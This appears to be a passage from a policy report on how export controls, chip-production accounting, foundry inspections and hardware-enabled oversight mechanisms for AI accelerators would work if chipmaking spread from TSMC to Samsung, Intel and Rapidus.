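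BIS gave the foundries this job because so few companies can make advanced chips, and Barnett finds concentration attractive for the same reason. Three or four foundries would still be few enough, and the rule doesn't favour any one of them. All eight companies reportedly evaluating Intel's 14A process were on the first list of approved designers, so they would have had the same status at Intel as at TSMC. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on that list, though OpenAI's partner Broadcom was. A developer that went to Samsung without an approved partner would need its own approval or authorised status.

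### Whether the rule is still in force

The due-diligence rule is still in force, though its legal position was unclear for more than a year. In February 2025, BIS (2025) corrected the licence requirement that the rule had added. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had published a day before the due-diligence rule. The worldwide licence requirement for foundries had first appeared in that scheme, so Moolenaar warned that a foundry might conclude it could now ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without checks. He added that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the due-diligence rule.

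Authorised status was due to become much narrower on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, an unapproved designer will have to apply for approval and will keep authorised status for only 180 days after applying. A slow review would hurt Samsung and Intel more than TSMC, because they need new customers and TSMC is sold out. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS took longer to process licence applications in 2025 and early 2026.

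On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), settled much of the uncertainty. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the presumption about advanced chips, but left fewer ways to overcome it. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also kept its worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

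The main change for foundries concerns small designers. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a low transistor count no longer exempts an order from the licence requirement if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia and certain other countries, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The foundry now needs a licence unless the designer qualifies as approved or authorised. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using disguised subsidiaries in Southeast Asia to order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

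BIS has shown little sign yet of enforcing the due-diligence rule against foundries. None of the cases that Miller & Chevalier highlight up to June 2026 involved a foundry breaking it. Foundries may be complying, or BIS may not have found any violations. In his August letter, Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had discovered any diversion.

### Whether three foundries would screen customers better than one

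Competition makes it easier for a dishonest customer to find a foundry that will accept it. As an invented example, suppose each foundry has a 10% chance of mistaking a front company for a real designer. If the front company can try three foundries that judge independently, its chance of being accepted rises to 27%. The problem is real because BIS's quarterly reports cover the chips a foundry sold and not the customers it turned away, so Samsung wouldn't learn from them that TSMC had refused someone the month before.

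Samsung and Intel also have more reason than TSMC does to accept a doubtful order. TSMC can't supply all its existing customers, so it loses little by turning one away. Intel has been looking for outside customers for years, and even a small order would help it show that its foundry works. An order of Sophgo's size would use only about a ninth of the capacity of the 14A fab that Piper Sandler thinks Intel might equip.

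A fine would hurt TSMC's smaller rivals more than it would hurt TSMC. A $1 billion fine would equal almost a third of the quarterly revenue of Samsung's foundry business. These rivals also have fewer customers, which may make an unusual order easier to notice.

Having several foundries helps most when a foundry itself makes the mistake. If TSMC misread a rule, or decided that the due-diligence rule no longer applied, the error could affect nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. The same error at Samsung would affect far fewer today. But Sophgo needed only one foundry willing to make a few thousand wafers a month, so for customers like it, the weakest screening in the industry matters more than the average.

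Front companies are also getting harder to recognise. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reports that more Chinese technology companies are setting up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to look less Chinese. Many of them presumably want to avoid tariffs or reassure customers, not smuggle chips. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for advanced chips (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A foundry can apply that rule only if it finds out who owns the customer.

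On balance, three foundries screening customers separately would probably be easier to deceive than TSMC alone. Sharing the names of rejected customers would remove much of that disadvantage. The foundries might worry that exchanging customer information would break antitrust law, so the simplest arrangement would be for each to report refusals to BIS, which could warn the others.

### Washington as a part-owner of Intel

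In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy just under 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had promised but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% if Intel's stake in its foundry business fell below 51%.

The stake adds little to the government's control over Intel. The government can already license Intel's exports, fine it and attach conditions to its subsidies, and a shareholder with a tenth of the votes couldn't order the company to admit inspectors. The warrant is more useful because it makes selling the foundry, perhaps to a foreign buyer, more expensive for Intel.

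The stake also gives the government a reason to treat Intel gently, though the incentive is more political than financial. If BIS fined Intel $1 billion, the Treasury would collect the money while the government's shares lost perhaps $100 million in value. But officials have spent public money on Intel's recovery and pressed companies to use American fabs, so they would be embarrassed if a strict inspection drove away Intel's first big customer.

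BIS also makes decisions that affect Intel's competitors, such as which designers it approves, how quickly it grants licences and how large a penalty TSMC should pay. Even if those decisions were fair, people in Taiwan or South Korea could reasonably suspect that the US government was helping its own company. That suspicion would make it harder to persuade their governments to enforce American rules.

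Other governments have similar conflicts of interest. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board. Japan has put public money into Rapidus, and the company's failure would be as awkward for the Japanese government as Intel's would be for the US government. If every regulator is also an investor, inspections of each foundry by officials from more than one country would help.

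### Where allies have gone their own way

Allied governments broadly accept American controls on China, but their own rules don't fully match them. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Because of the same gap, South Korea did not stop Samsung from selling large amounts of memory to China just before that month's restrictions.

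Taiwan has since moved closer to the American position. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need permission from Taipei as well as Washington to supply them. But the two governments disagree about where TSMC should make its chips. Taiwan rejected an American proposal to divide production equally between the two countries.

South Korea's main disagreement with Washington has been over factories in China. At the end of 2025, BIS withdrew a standing permission that let three Samsung and SK Hynix facilities in China receive American equipment without individual licences. The companies later received annual approvals instead, so they depend on a decision in Washington each year. The November 2026 rule created another source of friction. 이 reports that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers may lose orders from small foreign designers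 that had relied on the transistor count.

Rapidus may run into the same problem. In October 2026, several Malaysian chip designers joined its network of partners for 2nm chips (Tan, 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*). Six weeks later, the American rule made it harder for Japanese foundries to make advanced chips for designers in Malaysia. The Japanese government is subsidising Rapidus and has good reason to want those customers, but the American government also has good reason to check them.

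American policy has also changed repeatedly. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, suspended during trade talks with China a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, and loosened its licensing of some AI chips for China. Morrison Foerster notes that allied governments had protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. If a foundry in Seoul had to satisfy both the American and South Korean governments, the American rule could change before South Korea updated its own to match.

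Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions and tighter licensing. The threat of these measures could push governments to cooperate, but it probably wouldn't make them want to share sensitive production records.

### Signs that authority holds across foundries

Ideally, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would write the same presumption into their own laws, with the same transistor count and the same lists of approved designers and packagers. Their officials could then inspect fabs and punish violations without relying on American jurisdiction, and the controls would stay in force if American policy changed.

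A system for alerting other foundries when one refuses a suspicious order would be nearly as important. Governments could test it by having investigators pose as a new chip designer and place the same suspicious order with TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus. If one foundry refused and another then accepted the order, officials would have found a gap that a real front company could exploit.

If Intel broke the due-diligence rule and BIS penalised it as heavily as it would penalise TSMC or Samsung, other governments would have less reason to see the rule as industrial policy.

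## Counting and tracking chips made at several foundries

Legal authority over a foundry is of little use to a regulator who can't tell how many chips the foundry has made. With good records, counting chips from three foundries is not much harder than counting chips from one. But a regulator who has only wafer counts must estimate how many chips on each wafer work, and that estimate is least accurate for a foundry that is new to AI chips.

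### Following a chip through the records

A regulator could track AI chips the way a shop checks its stock. At each step from the fab to the data centre, it would add the chips that came in to the previous count, subtract those that went out, and compare the result with the number on hand.

| Step | What should balance | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers still in the fab | Foundry |
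| Die testing | Dies on finished wafers = good dies + failed dies | Foundry or test contractor, and usually the chip designer |
| Packaging | Good dies received = dies in working packages + dies in failed packages + dies in storage | Packaging company |
| Sale | Working packages = packages sold + packages in stock | Chip designer and server maker |
| Installation | Chips delivered = chips installed + spares + chips destroyed | Data-centre operator |

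The records needed to count and track chips are often spread across several companies. For Google's Humufish chip, a regulator would probably need records from TSMC, MediaTek, Intel and Google. The company that commissions a chip usually has the most complete records. If OpenAI bought chips from both TSMC and Samsung, its purchase records would cover both foundries, and a regulator could compare them with each foundry's reports.

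A wafer spends months in the fab, so a quarter's wafer starts won't match the same quarter's packages even if everyone reports honestly. Tracking batches works better. Fabs usually move wafers in numbered lots of up to 25, but packaging plants may combine dies from different lots, or even different foundries, in one package. The package record therefore has to list the dies inside, which is much easier if each die has its own ID number.

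### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two foundries make the same kind of large die, with 60 on each wafer, and the regulator has to estimate their yields.

| | Mature foundry | Newer foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Estimated yield | 70%, give or take 2 points | 50%, give or take 10 points |
| Good dies | 420,000, give or take 12,000 | 150,000, give or take 30,000 |

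The total is 570,000 good dies, and it could be wrong by 42,000 if both estimates are off in the same direction. The newer foundry makes about a quarter of the good dies but accounts for over 70% of the possible error. Moving a third of the 15,000 wafers from the mature foundry to the newer one more than doubled the possible error, from 18,000 dies to 42,000.

At two dies per accelerator, 42,000 dies would make 21,000 accelerators, or about 7% of the total. Export controls could still work despite an error of that size, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not. Even if each accelerator were no better than an H100, 21,000 of them would fill more than 1,300 clusters at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

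This uncertainty comes mainly from the newer foundry's average yield, which the regulator doesn't know. A new foundry is still improving its yield and has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Random defects also make the number of working chips vary from wafer to wafer, as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) notes, but most of that variation evens out over thousands of wafers. If each die at the newer foundry had an independent 50% chance of working, random variation would typically shift the total by fewer than 300 dies. Defects tend to cluster, which raises that figure, but probably not to anywhere near 30,000.

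### What die-test records add

A regulator with the test record for every die wouldn't need to estimate the yield. If one record in 1,000 were wrong, the error across the 900,000 dies in the example would be at most 900 dies, down from 42,000. That is still enough for 450 accelerators, so even good records wouldn't satisfy the draft treaty on their own.

Foundries would also have to keep honest records. A foundry could mark good dies as failed and sell them secretly. The newer foundry could hide them among its 150,000 failed dies, so a poor yield makes secret sales harder to detect as well as making the chip count less certain.

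Inspectors could deal with this by retesting a random sample of the rejects, which the foundry would have to keep. If 1,000 of the 150,000 rejects actually worked, a sample of about 450 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 worked, inspectors would need to test about 4,400 for the same chance. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would count defective chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction. Governments could apply the same rule to failed dies.

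A rejected die that turns out to work wouldn't prove fraud, because tests are sometimes wrong and a die that fails as a top accelerator may still pass as a cheaper one. The foundry would have to declare in advance what counts as a pass for each product.

Memory sales provide a separate check. The 570,000 dies would make at most 285,000 accelerators, which would need 1.71 million memory stacks at six each. If memory makers had shipped 1.8 million stacks for that product, the other 90,000 might be spares or scrap, or they might be in 15,000 undeclared accelerators. Chips that don't use stacked memory would have to be counted another way.

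### What the published schemes require

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip, and much of the later work builds on it. Monitors would watch production at the fabs, for example with continuous video of key machines. Companies would move wafers and dies securely between production steps, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a fuller system of registers, licences and penalties.

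| Proposal | What companies or governments declare | Who inspects | What happens after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The holder of each wafer and die, and the owner of each chip | An international consortium of governments | The last holder is responsible |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Production volumes, specifications, sales, wafer batches and chip transfers | National regulators and international inspectors | Fines, lost licences, export bans or loss of supplies |
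| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Chip numbers and designs, for comparison with what is authorised | Left open | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | All chips in large clusters, updated every 90 days, and new chips from fabrication onwards | The treaty's technical body and member governments | Production stops where tracking isn't working |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Each new chip, from fabrication to installation | Left open | Production stops at fabs that can't be tracked, with other responses left open |

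Al Ramiah and colleagues would have chipmakers log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof digital ledger, possibly a blockchain. This would stop a foundry from changing an entry later, but not from making a false entry in the first place. The audits they propose matter more, because inspectors, sometimes arriving unannounced, would compare the ledger with the fab's own logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large buyers.

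The paper lists many penalties but doesn't say how big a discrepancy would trigger them. In the worked example, a regulator who investigated every gap at the newer foundry would constantly accuse honest people, while one who ignored gaps of up to 30,000 dies could miss 15,000 accelerators. The threshold would have to depend on the quality of the records, so a foundry that shared its die test results would face fewer false alarms but could hide less.

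Shavit's rule about the last holder suits an industry with several companies. If TSMC sends dies to Intel for packaging, TSMC wants payment for every die it ships and Intel doesn't want to be blamed for dies it never received, so they have opposite reasons to count carefully. When TSMC does both jobs, a regulator has only TSMC's count of the dies that went from fabrication to packaging. Splitting the work this way gives the regulator another company to inspect, but also an independent count.

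Counting chips at the fab isn't enough, and the Sophgo case is the best argument for tracking them all the way to installation. TSMC's production accounts could have balanced, because it delivered the dies to the customer that had ordered them. The gap would have appeared only later, when the dies didn't turn up in products that Sophgo had declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only three included fab inspections. The count of three may be slightly low, since Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe physical audits of factories. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest random visits to check that production lines aren't making unregistered AI chips. Such visits would be particularly useful at Samsung and Intel, which also make phone and PC processors.

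Researchers disagree about how ready fab inspections are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates their readiness "medium", meaning they need significant work before use. Scher and Thiergart had earlier rated it "high" and thought governments could introduce inspections in under a year. But Scher and Thiergart assumed political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and said they had low confidence in most of their ratings. "Medium" seems more realistic for inspections at competing companies in several countries.

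### How many fabs matter

Scher and Thiergart estimate that cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 facilities, but they rely partly on TSMC's own list of its fabs, so the estimate may leave out rivals' plants. Shavit's count of fewer than two dozen plants at 14nm or below is broader, but it comes from a 2023 Wikipedia list. Scher and colleagues use a narrower definition and think only two or three plants support TSMC's 5nm node. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of that node.

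If customers moved AI orders to Samsung and Intel, inspectors would need to add these sites:

| Site | Most relevant process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Hwaseong, South Korea | 3nm and 2nm | In production |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 5nm and 4nm | In production |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2nm | Being brought into use |
| Intel, Hillsboro, Oregon | 18A and 14A | Development and early production |
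| Intel, Chandler, Arizona, Fab 52 | 18A | In production |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona, Fab 62 | Not settled | Shell nearly complete |
| Intel, Leixlip, Ireland | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | In production |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | Not settled | Under construction |

That is five sites now and three more later. TSMC has about five sites for 7nm and newer processes, so the total would be around ten today and 13 once the other three opened. SMIC's advanced plants would add a few more if China agreed to inspections. The estimate of fewer than 20 therefore still holds with diversification, as long as it refers to sites that make advanced processors.

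Other definitions give higher numbers. A 14nm limit would add older plants, such as Samsung's in Austin and Intel's in Israel. TSMC's Tainan site consists of several buildings, each as big as many companies' entire fabs, and inspectors would have to cover them all. TSMC's growth may matter more than its rivals', because the chip and packaging plants it is already planning could push the total past 20 even if Samsung and Intel won no more AI orders.

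The number of fabs also understates the work, because most of these schemes would track chips through packaging and testing as well.

### Trade secrets and cost

Rivals can use a foundry's yield to work out its costs, and customers can use it to judge how hard they can bargain. Samsung and TSMC would each worry that an inspector who visited both might carry information between them.

Industry has defeated inspections on such grounds before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. For data centres, the paper proposes narrow inspections, in which inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks.

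This works less well in a fab, because the number the foundry wants to keep secret is the one inspectors need. Inspectors could still examine far less than the full records. The 5,000 wafers at the newer foundry make up 200 lots. If lot yields typically differed from the average by 5 points, inspectors could estimate the average yield to within about 2 points from the results for 20 randomly chosen lots. The possible error would fall from 30,000 dies to about 6,000, and the foundry would keep 90% of its test data private.

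The foundry would have to finalize its records before it knew which lots the inspectors would choose. Scher and Thiergart describe a suitable method called cryptographic escrow, in which a company hands over all its data in encrypted form and later unlocks only selected parts. The company can't change the data after handing it over, and inspectors can't read the parts that stay locked. The regulator would still learn each foundry's approximate yield, so it would need separate teams for competing companies or strict rules about what staff could share.

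None of these papers gives a price for inspecting a fab, but staff costs would probably be small compared with the value of the chips. If the worked example covers one month and each foundry has 30 inspectors who each cost $300,000 a year, the inspectors would cost $1.5 million in total. The 285,000 accelerators would be worth almost $9 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000.

Delays would cost far more, since inspections that held up production for a single day would delay about $300 million worth of accelerators. Inspectors should therefore work from records, cameras and stored rejects without stopping the line. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, publishes guidance on designing plants that are easy and cheap to inspect. Samsung and Intel could still design some of their unfinished fabs this way. In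 older fabs, inspectors would have to work with the existing layout.

Stricter checks can also make governments and companies less willing to comply, a risk Shavit raises about the most demanding measures for verifying training runs. This is a good reason to start with samples of test data and ask for full records only if the samples leave too much uncertainty.

### A pilot at two competing foundries

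Al Ramiah and colleagues think a production register could begin as a voluntary scheme, with incentives for companies that join. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding.

A useful pilot would involve TSMC and either Samsung or Intel. Ideally, both foundries would make dies for one customer, and a third company would package at least some of them. Inspectors would follow every lot for several months. By the end, they should be able to say whether the smallest loss they could reliably detect was in the tens, hundreds or thousands of dies. That would show which policies the system could support. If it could only detect losses of 1,000 dies or more, it would be good enough for most export controls but not for the draft treaty.

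The organisers should also try to cheat, with the companies' permission, by secretly removing some dies, marking working ones as failed, or sending a batch to the wrong packaging plant. Inspectors wouldn't know whether or when this would happen. The results should include false alarms as well as successful detections, because the system won't last if inspectors accuse an honest foundry every month.

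Confidentiality needs a similar test. An outside team could take everything one foundry received from the pilot and try to estimate the other foundry's yield. If the estimate came within a few percentage points, the companies would be right to refuse a permanent system.

The pilot should also settle who has to explain a mismatch and how quickly. If TSMC's records show that 10,000 dies left its fab but the packager counted only 9,900, the two companies and the regulator need to have already agreed on who searches for the missing 100, who pays for them, and how long production can continue while they are missing.

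## Building oversight functions into chips made at different foundries

Even with perfect factory records, a regulator would know how many chips exist but not where they are a year later or what they are running. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could supply that information, and some could stop a chip whose owner breaks the rules. When a chip's production moves to another foundry, engineers can keep most of the mechanism and redo only a few special circuits and the handling of secret keys. A company designing its first accelerator may have to build the whole mechanism from scratch, so the growing number of designers is a harder problem than the growing number of foundries.

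### The parts of an oversight function

An oversight function can have up to five parts, which come from different stages of production.

1. Logic. The designer writes this as code, and versions of the chip made at different foundries can share it.
2. Foundry-specific circuits. Fuses are tiny links that a tester can permanently alter to store a number. Mask ROM is memory whose contents are part of the printed pattern. Random number generators and sensors that detect interference also depend on the electrical behaviour of a particular process.
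3. Keys. A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets a chip sign messages. Test equipment typically writes a different key into each chip's fuses.
4. The package, which can include an enclosure that detects intrusion.
5. Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. The designer can change it after the sale.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a functional prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ones are only concepts. None of the functions described below is rated "currently deployable."

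### Location from signal delay

To check where a chip is, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in part of southern China. It might still be in Singapore on a slow connection, so officials would have to test it again or send an inspector.

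When a chip's location is checked by timing signals between it and landmark servers, its owner can delay a signal to make the chip look farther away but can't speed it up to make the chip look nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and seldom in a straight line, so the landmarks have to be fairly close to the chip. A good result would show that the chip was not in China, which is what American officials mainly want to know, but it would not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

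Ansari rates the software version as near-term and says a tamper-resistant hardware version requires R&D. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET is more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and recommends adding physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

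The choice of foundry has almost no effect on the timing, but it can affect the security of the key. If someone copied a chip's key onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer could answer for the chip, wherever the chip was.

### Signed firmware and attestation

Two functions protect the key and the software that uses it. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the designer's digital signature on the firmware and rejects altered versions. Then, in a step called attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running, signs the fingerprint with its own key and sends it to an outside party.

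Nvidia's H100 already does both, using keys fused into it at manufacture. Ansari therefore rates attestation built on such commercial features as near-term. Attestation that could resist a government with the chip in its own laboratory would require R&D, because Nvidia designed these features to isolate cloud customers from one another, not to protect the processor from physical attack. Proving what a whole training run did is also still at the R&D stage, because a run uses hundreds or thousands of chips.

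The strength these functions need depends on who might attack them. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly try to change software, and signed firmware makes that difficult. A government could take individual chips apart, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that chips need not prevent every attack on the hardware, as long as attacks leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

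### Meters, licences and FlexHEG

A meter records how much computation a chip has done. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data transfers, so adapting those counters would be the cheapest approach. Ansari considers this the least secure option, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for debugging. A tamper-resistant meter requires R&D.

An expiring licence adds a limit to the meter. The regulator signs an allowance, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its mask ROM. Each licence contains a fresh random number from the chip, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The allowance falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when none is left. A milder version would cut performance to 1% after expiry.

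One detailed design spreads 10,000 small licence-checking blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use fewer than 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need to be larger to include defences against attack, but tripling their size would still take up only 1.5% of the transistors. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Ansari rates off-switches as requiring R&D, but calls remote disablement politically speculative because chip-importing countries are expected to resist it.

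The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second processor, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This processor could count operations, confirm which data a developer used for training, or show that certain operations never took place. It could also enforce rules that governments agree on after the chip is made, such as requiring a majority of them to approve some training runs. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

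FlexHEG requires R&D too. Nobody has manufactured one and tested it against physical attack, and its designers say strong physical security could take several years. They also don't know how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

| Function | What carries over to a new foundry | What a new foundry or packager disturbs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
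| Location by signal delay | Firmware and landmark servers | Storing and writing the key | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Signed firmware and attestation | Start-up logic and firmware | Fuses, mask ROM and key writing | Near-term with commercial features, R&D against governments |
| Metering | Counting logic and firmware | Circuits that protect the count | R&D |
| Expiring licences | Licence-checking logic | Mask ROM, random number generator and sensors | R&D, with remote disablement politically speculative |
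| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, if it is a separate die | The enclosure and the links to the accelerator | R&D |

FlexHEG might suit an industry with several foundries particularly well. If the guarantee processor were a separate die, one foundry could make it for everyone, perhaps on an older process, and packaging plants could join it to accelerators from TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Engineers would not have to adapt its design for each foundry. But the packaging plants would become more important to security because they would build the enclosure. A shortage of this one die could also delay accelerators across the industry.

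### What a second foundry would have to redo

Suppose OpenAI asked Samsung to make a Jalapeño chip with location checks and attestation. The code for the security logic and nearly all the firmware could stay the same. Engineers would replace the fuse memory with a version that works on Samsung's process. They would also retune the random number generator, because it relies on small electrical fluctuations that differ between processes.

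They would also have to repeat the security tests, because a circuit's power use and timing can reveal information about the key it is using, and both change with the layout. All this is a modest addition to a conversion that would already involve redrawing the whole chip.

Writing secret keys into the chips could be harder because it depends on who tests them. If TSMC tested one version and a contractor in another country tested the other, both sites would need secure equipment and a reliable record of every key. Alternatively, each chip could generate its own secret key, which nobody at the factory would see. The factory would record only the matching public key, but its staff would still have to be trustworthy, because a dishonest employee could register a key made on an ordinary computer as if it came from a genuine chip.

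### Why more designers are harder to handle than more foundries

If 12 companies each designed one accelerator and used one foundry, regulators would have to evaluate 12 versions of an oversight function. If three of those companies added a second foundry, there would be 15 versions, but the new ones would share their logic and firmware with existing versions. The total would also be 15 if three more companies designed accelerators instead, but their versions might have nothing in common with the rest. Designers also introduce new generations every year or two, so regulators would have to repeat much of this work.

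Accelerator design is still concentrated, so an agreement between regulators and the four largest American designers would cover most new American computing power. That might be enough for export controls, but a strict treaty would also have to include the smaller designers.

Custom accelerators also create a conflict of interest, whichever foundry makes them. When Nvidia vouches for a chip it sold to a cloud company, the company under inspection doesn't control the firmware. But Google and OpenAI design chips for their own use, so a regulator checking their training runs would rely on firmware and signatures from the companies it was checking. The regulator could approve the firmware itself, require a second signature from an independent body, or insist on a guarantee processor supplied by another company.

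A few design-services firms, such as Broadcom and MediaTek, could concentrate the work again by doing what a dozen developers would otherwise do separately. Each firm could adapt an approved security circuit to several foundries' processes and put it into every customer's chips. If Broadcom had already adapted the circuit to Samsung's process for one customer, it could reuse that version for the next.

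Design-services firms are a useful place to introduce a common circuit, but governments couldn't rely on them alone. The chip's developer would still control much of the firmware and could insist on holding the keys. It could also hire its own layout engineers, and an unpopular oversight requirement would give it another reason to do so. Nvidia and AMD lay out their own chips, so regulators would have to deal with them directly.

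### Checking that different fabs built the same circuit

An outside party would have to compare the TSMC layout and the Samsung layout separately with the same approved code, because the two layouts would differ even if both companies were honest.

1. Reviewers approve the code for the security circuit. FlexHEG's designers recommend starting from open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can examine.
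2. Software checks that the circuit in each foundry's layout performs the same logical functions as the approved code.
3. The reviewers record a digital fingerprint of each approved layout file, and inspectors confirm that the foundry used that file to make its patterned plates.
4. A laboratory tests finished chips, then takes a few apart and compares images of the security circuit with the layout.
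5. Inspectors check that each chip has the right fuse settings and a valid key.

Checking the last two steps requires very different sample sizes. If someone altered the patterned plates, every chip printed with them would have the same change, so inspecting a few chips from each set of plates might be enough. Test equipment writes fuses and keys one chip at a time, so a factory could alter only one chip in a hundred. Inspectors would then need to test about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, or about 3,000 if only one in a thousand were altered.

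These checks could still miss a hidden function, because software can confirm that the approved functions are present more easily than it can rule out an extra one. Some physical changes are also hard to see in an image, and a foundry could try to give inspectors only good samples. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of verifying oversight functions in new chips as "low", its category for methods without even a functional prototype. It rates fab inspections one level higher, so counting chips at several foundries is closer to practical use than proving what is inside them.

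Ansari considers governments more of a threat when they secretly change chips during design, manufacture or packaging than when they attack individual chips, because one change could affect a whole production run. If three foundries made the chips, a change at one would affect fewer of them, but inspectors would have to check all three. Governments would probably want their own experts to examine chips from foundries in rival countries.

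### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. bill that comes closest to making any of this compulsory is the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which had not become law by mid-November 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

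In June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill. It is much less strict than the original Senate version.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion, which can include audits or declarations by some owners |
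| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Foundries | Not mentioned | Exempt unless they also designed the chip |
| Physical changes for location checks | Not ruled out | Not required |
| Disabling chips | Officials must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No requirement for kill switches |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Expressly excluded |

Diversification is almost irrelevant to the June version because that version exempts foundries. If Samsung or Intel made an accelerator for OpenAI, the foundry would not have to add a security mechanism. Intel would have to add one to accelerators it designed itself. The Commerce Department could still ask any manufacturer for information to help the department keep a record of exported chips.

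In-house use does not exempt a custom accelerator under either version. The Senate version covers chips by their export classification, so it would apply if Google sent a sufficiently powerful TPU to its own data centre in Finland, but not if it installed the same chip in Oregon. Under the June version, the Commerce Department could accept Google's periodic declaration that all its chips abroad were accounted for, as long as Google kept secure and continuous control of them. Those chips might then need no new function.

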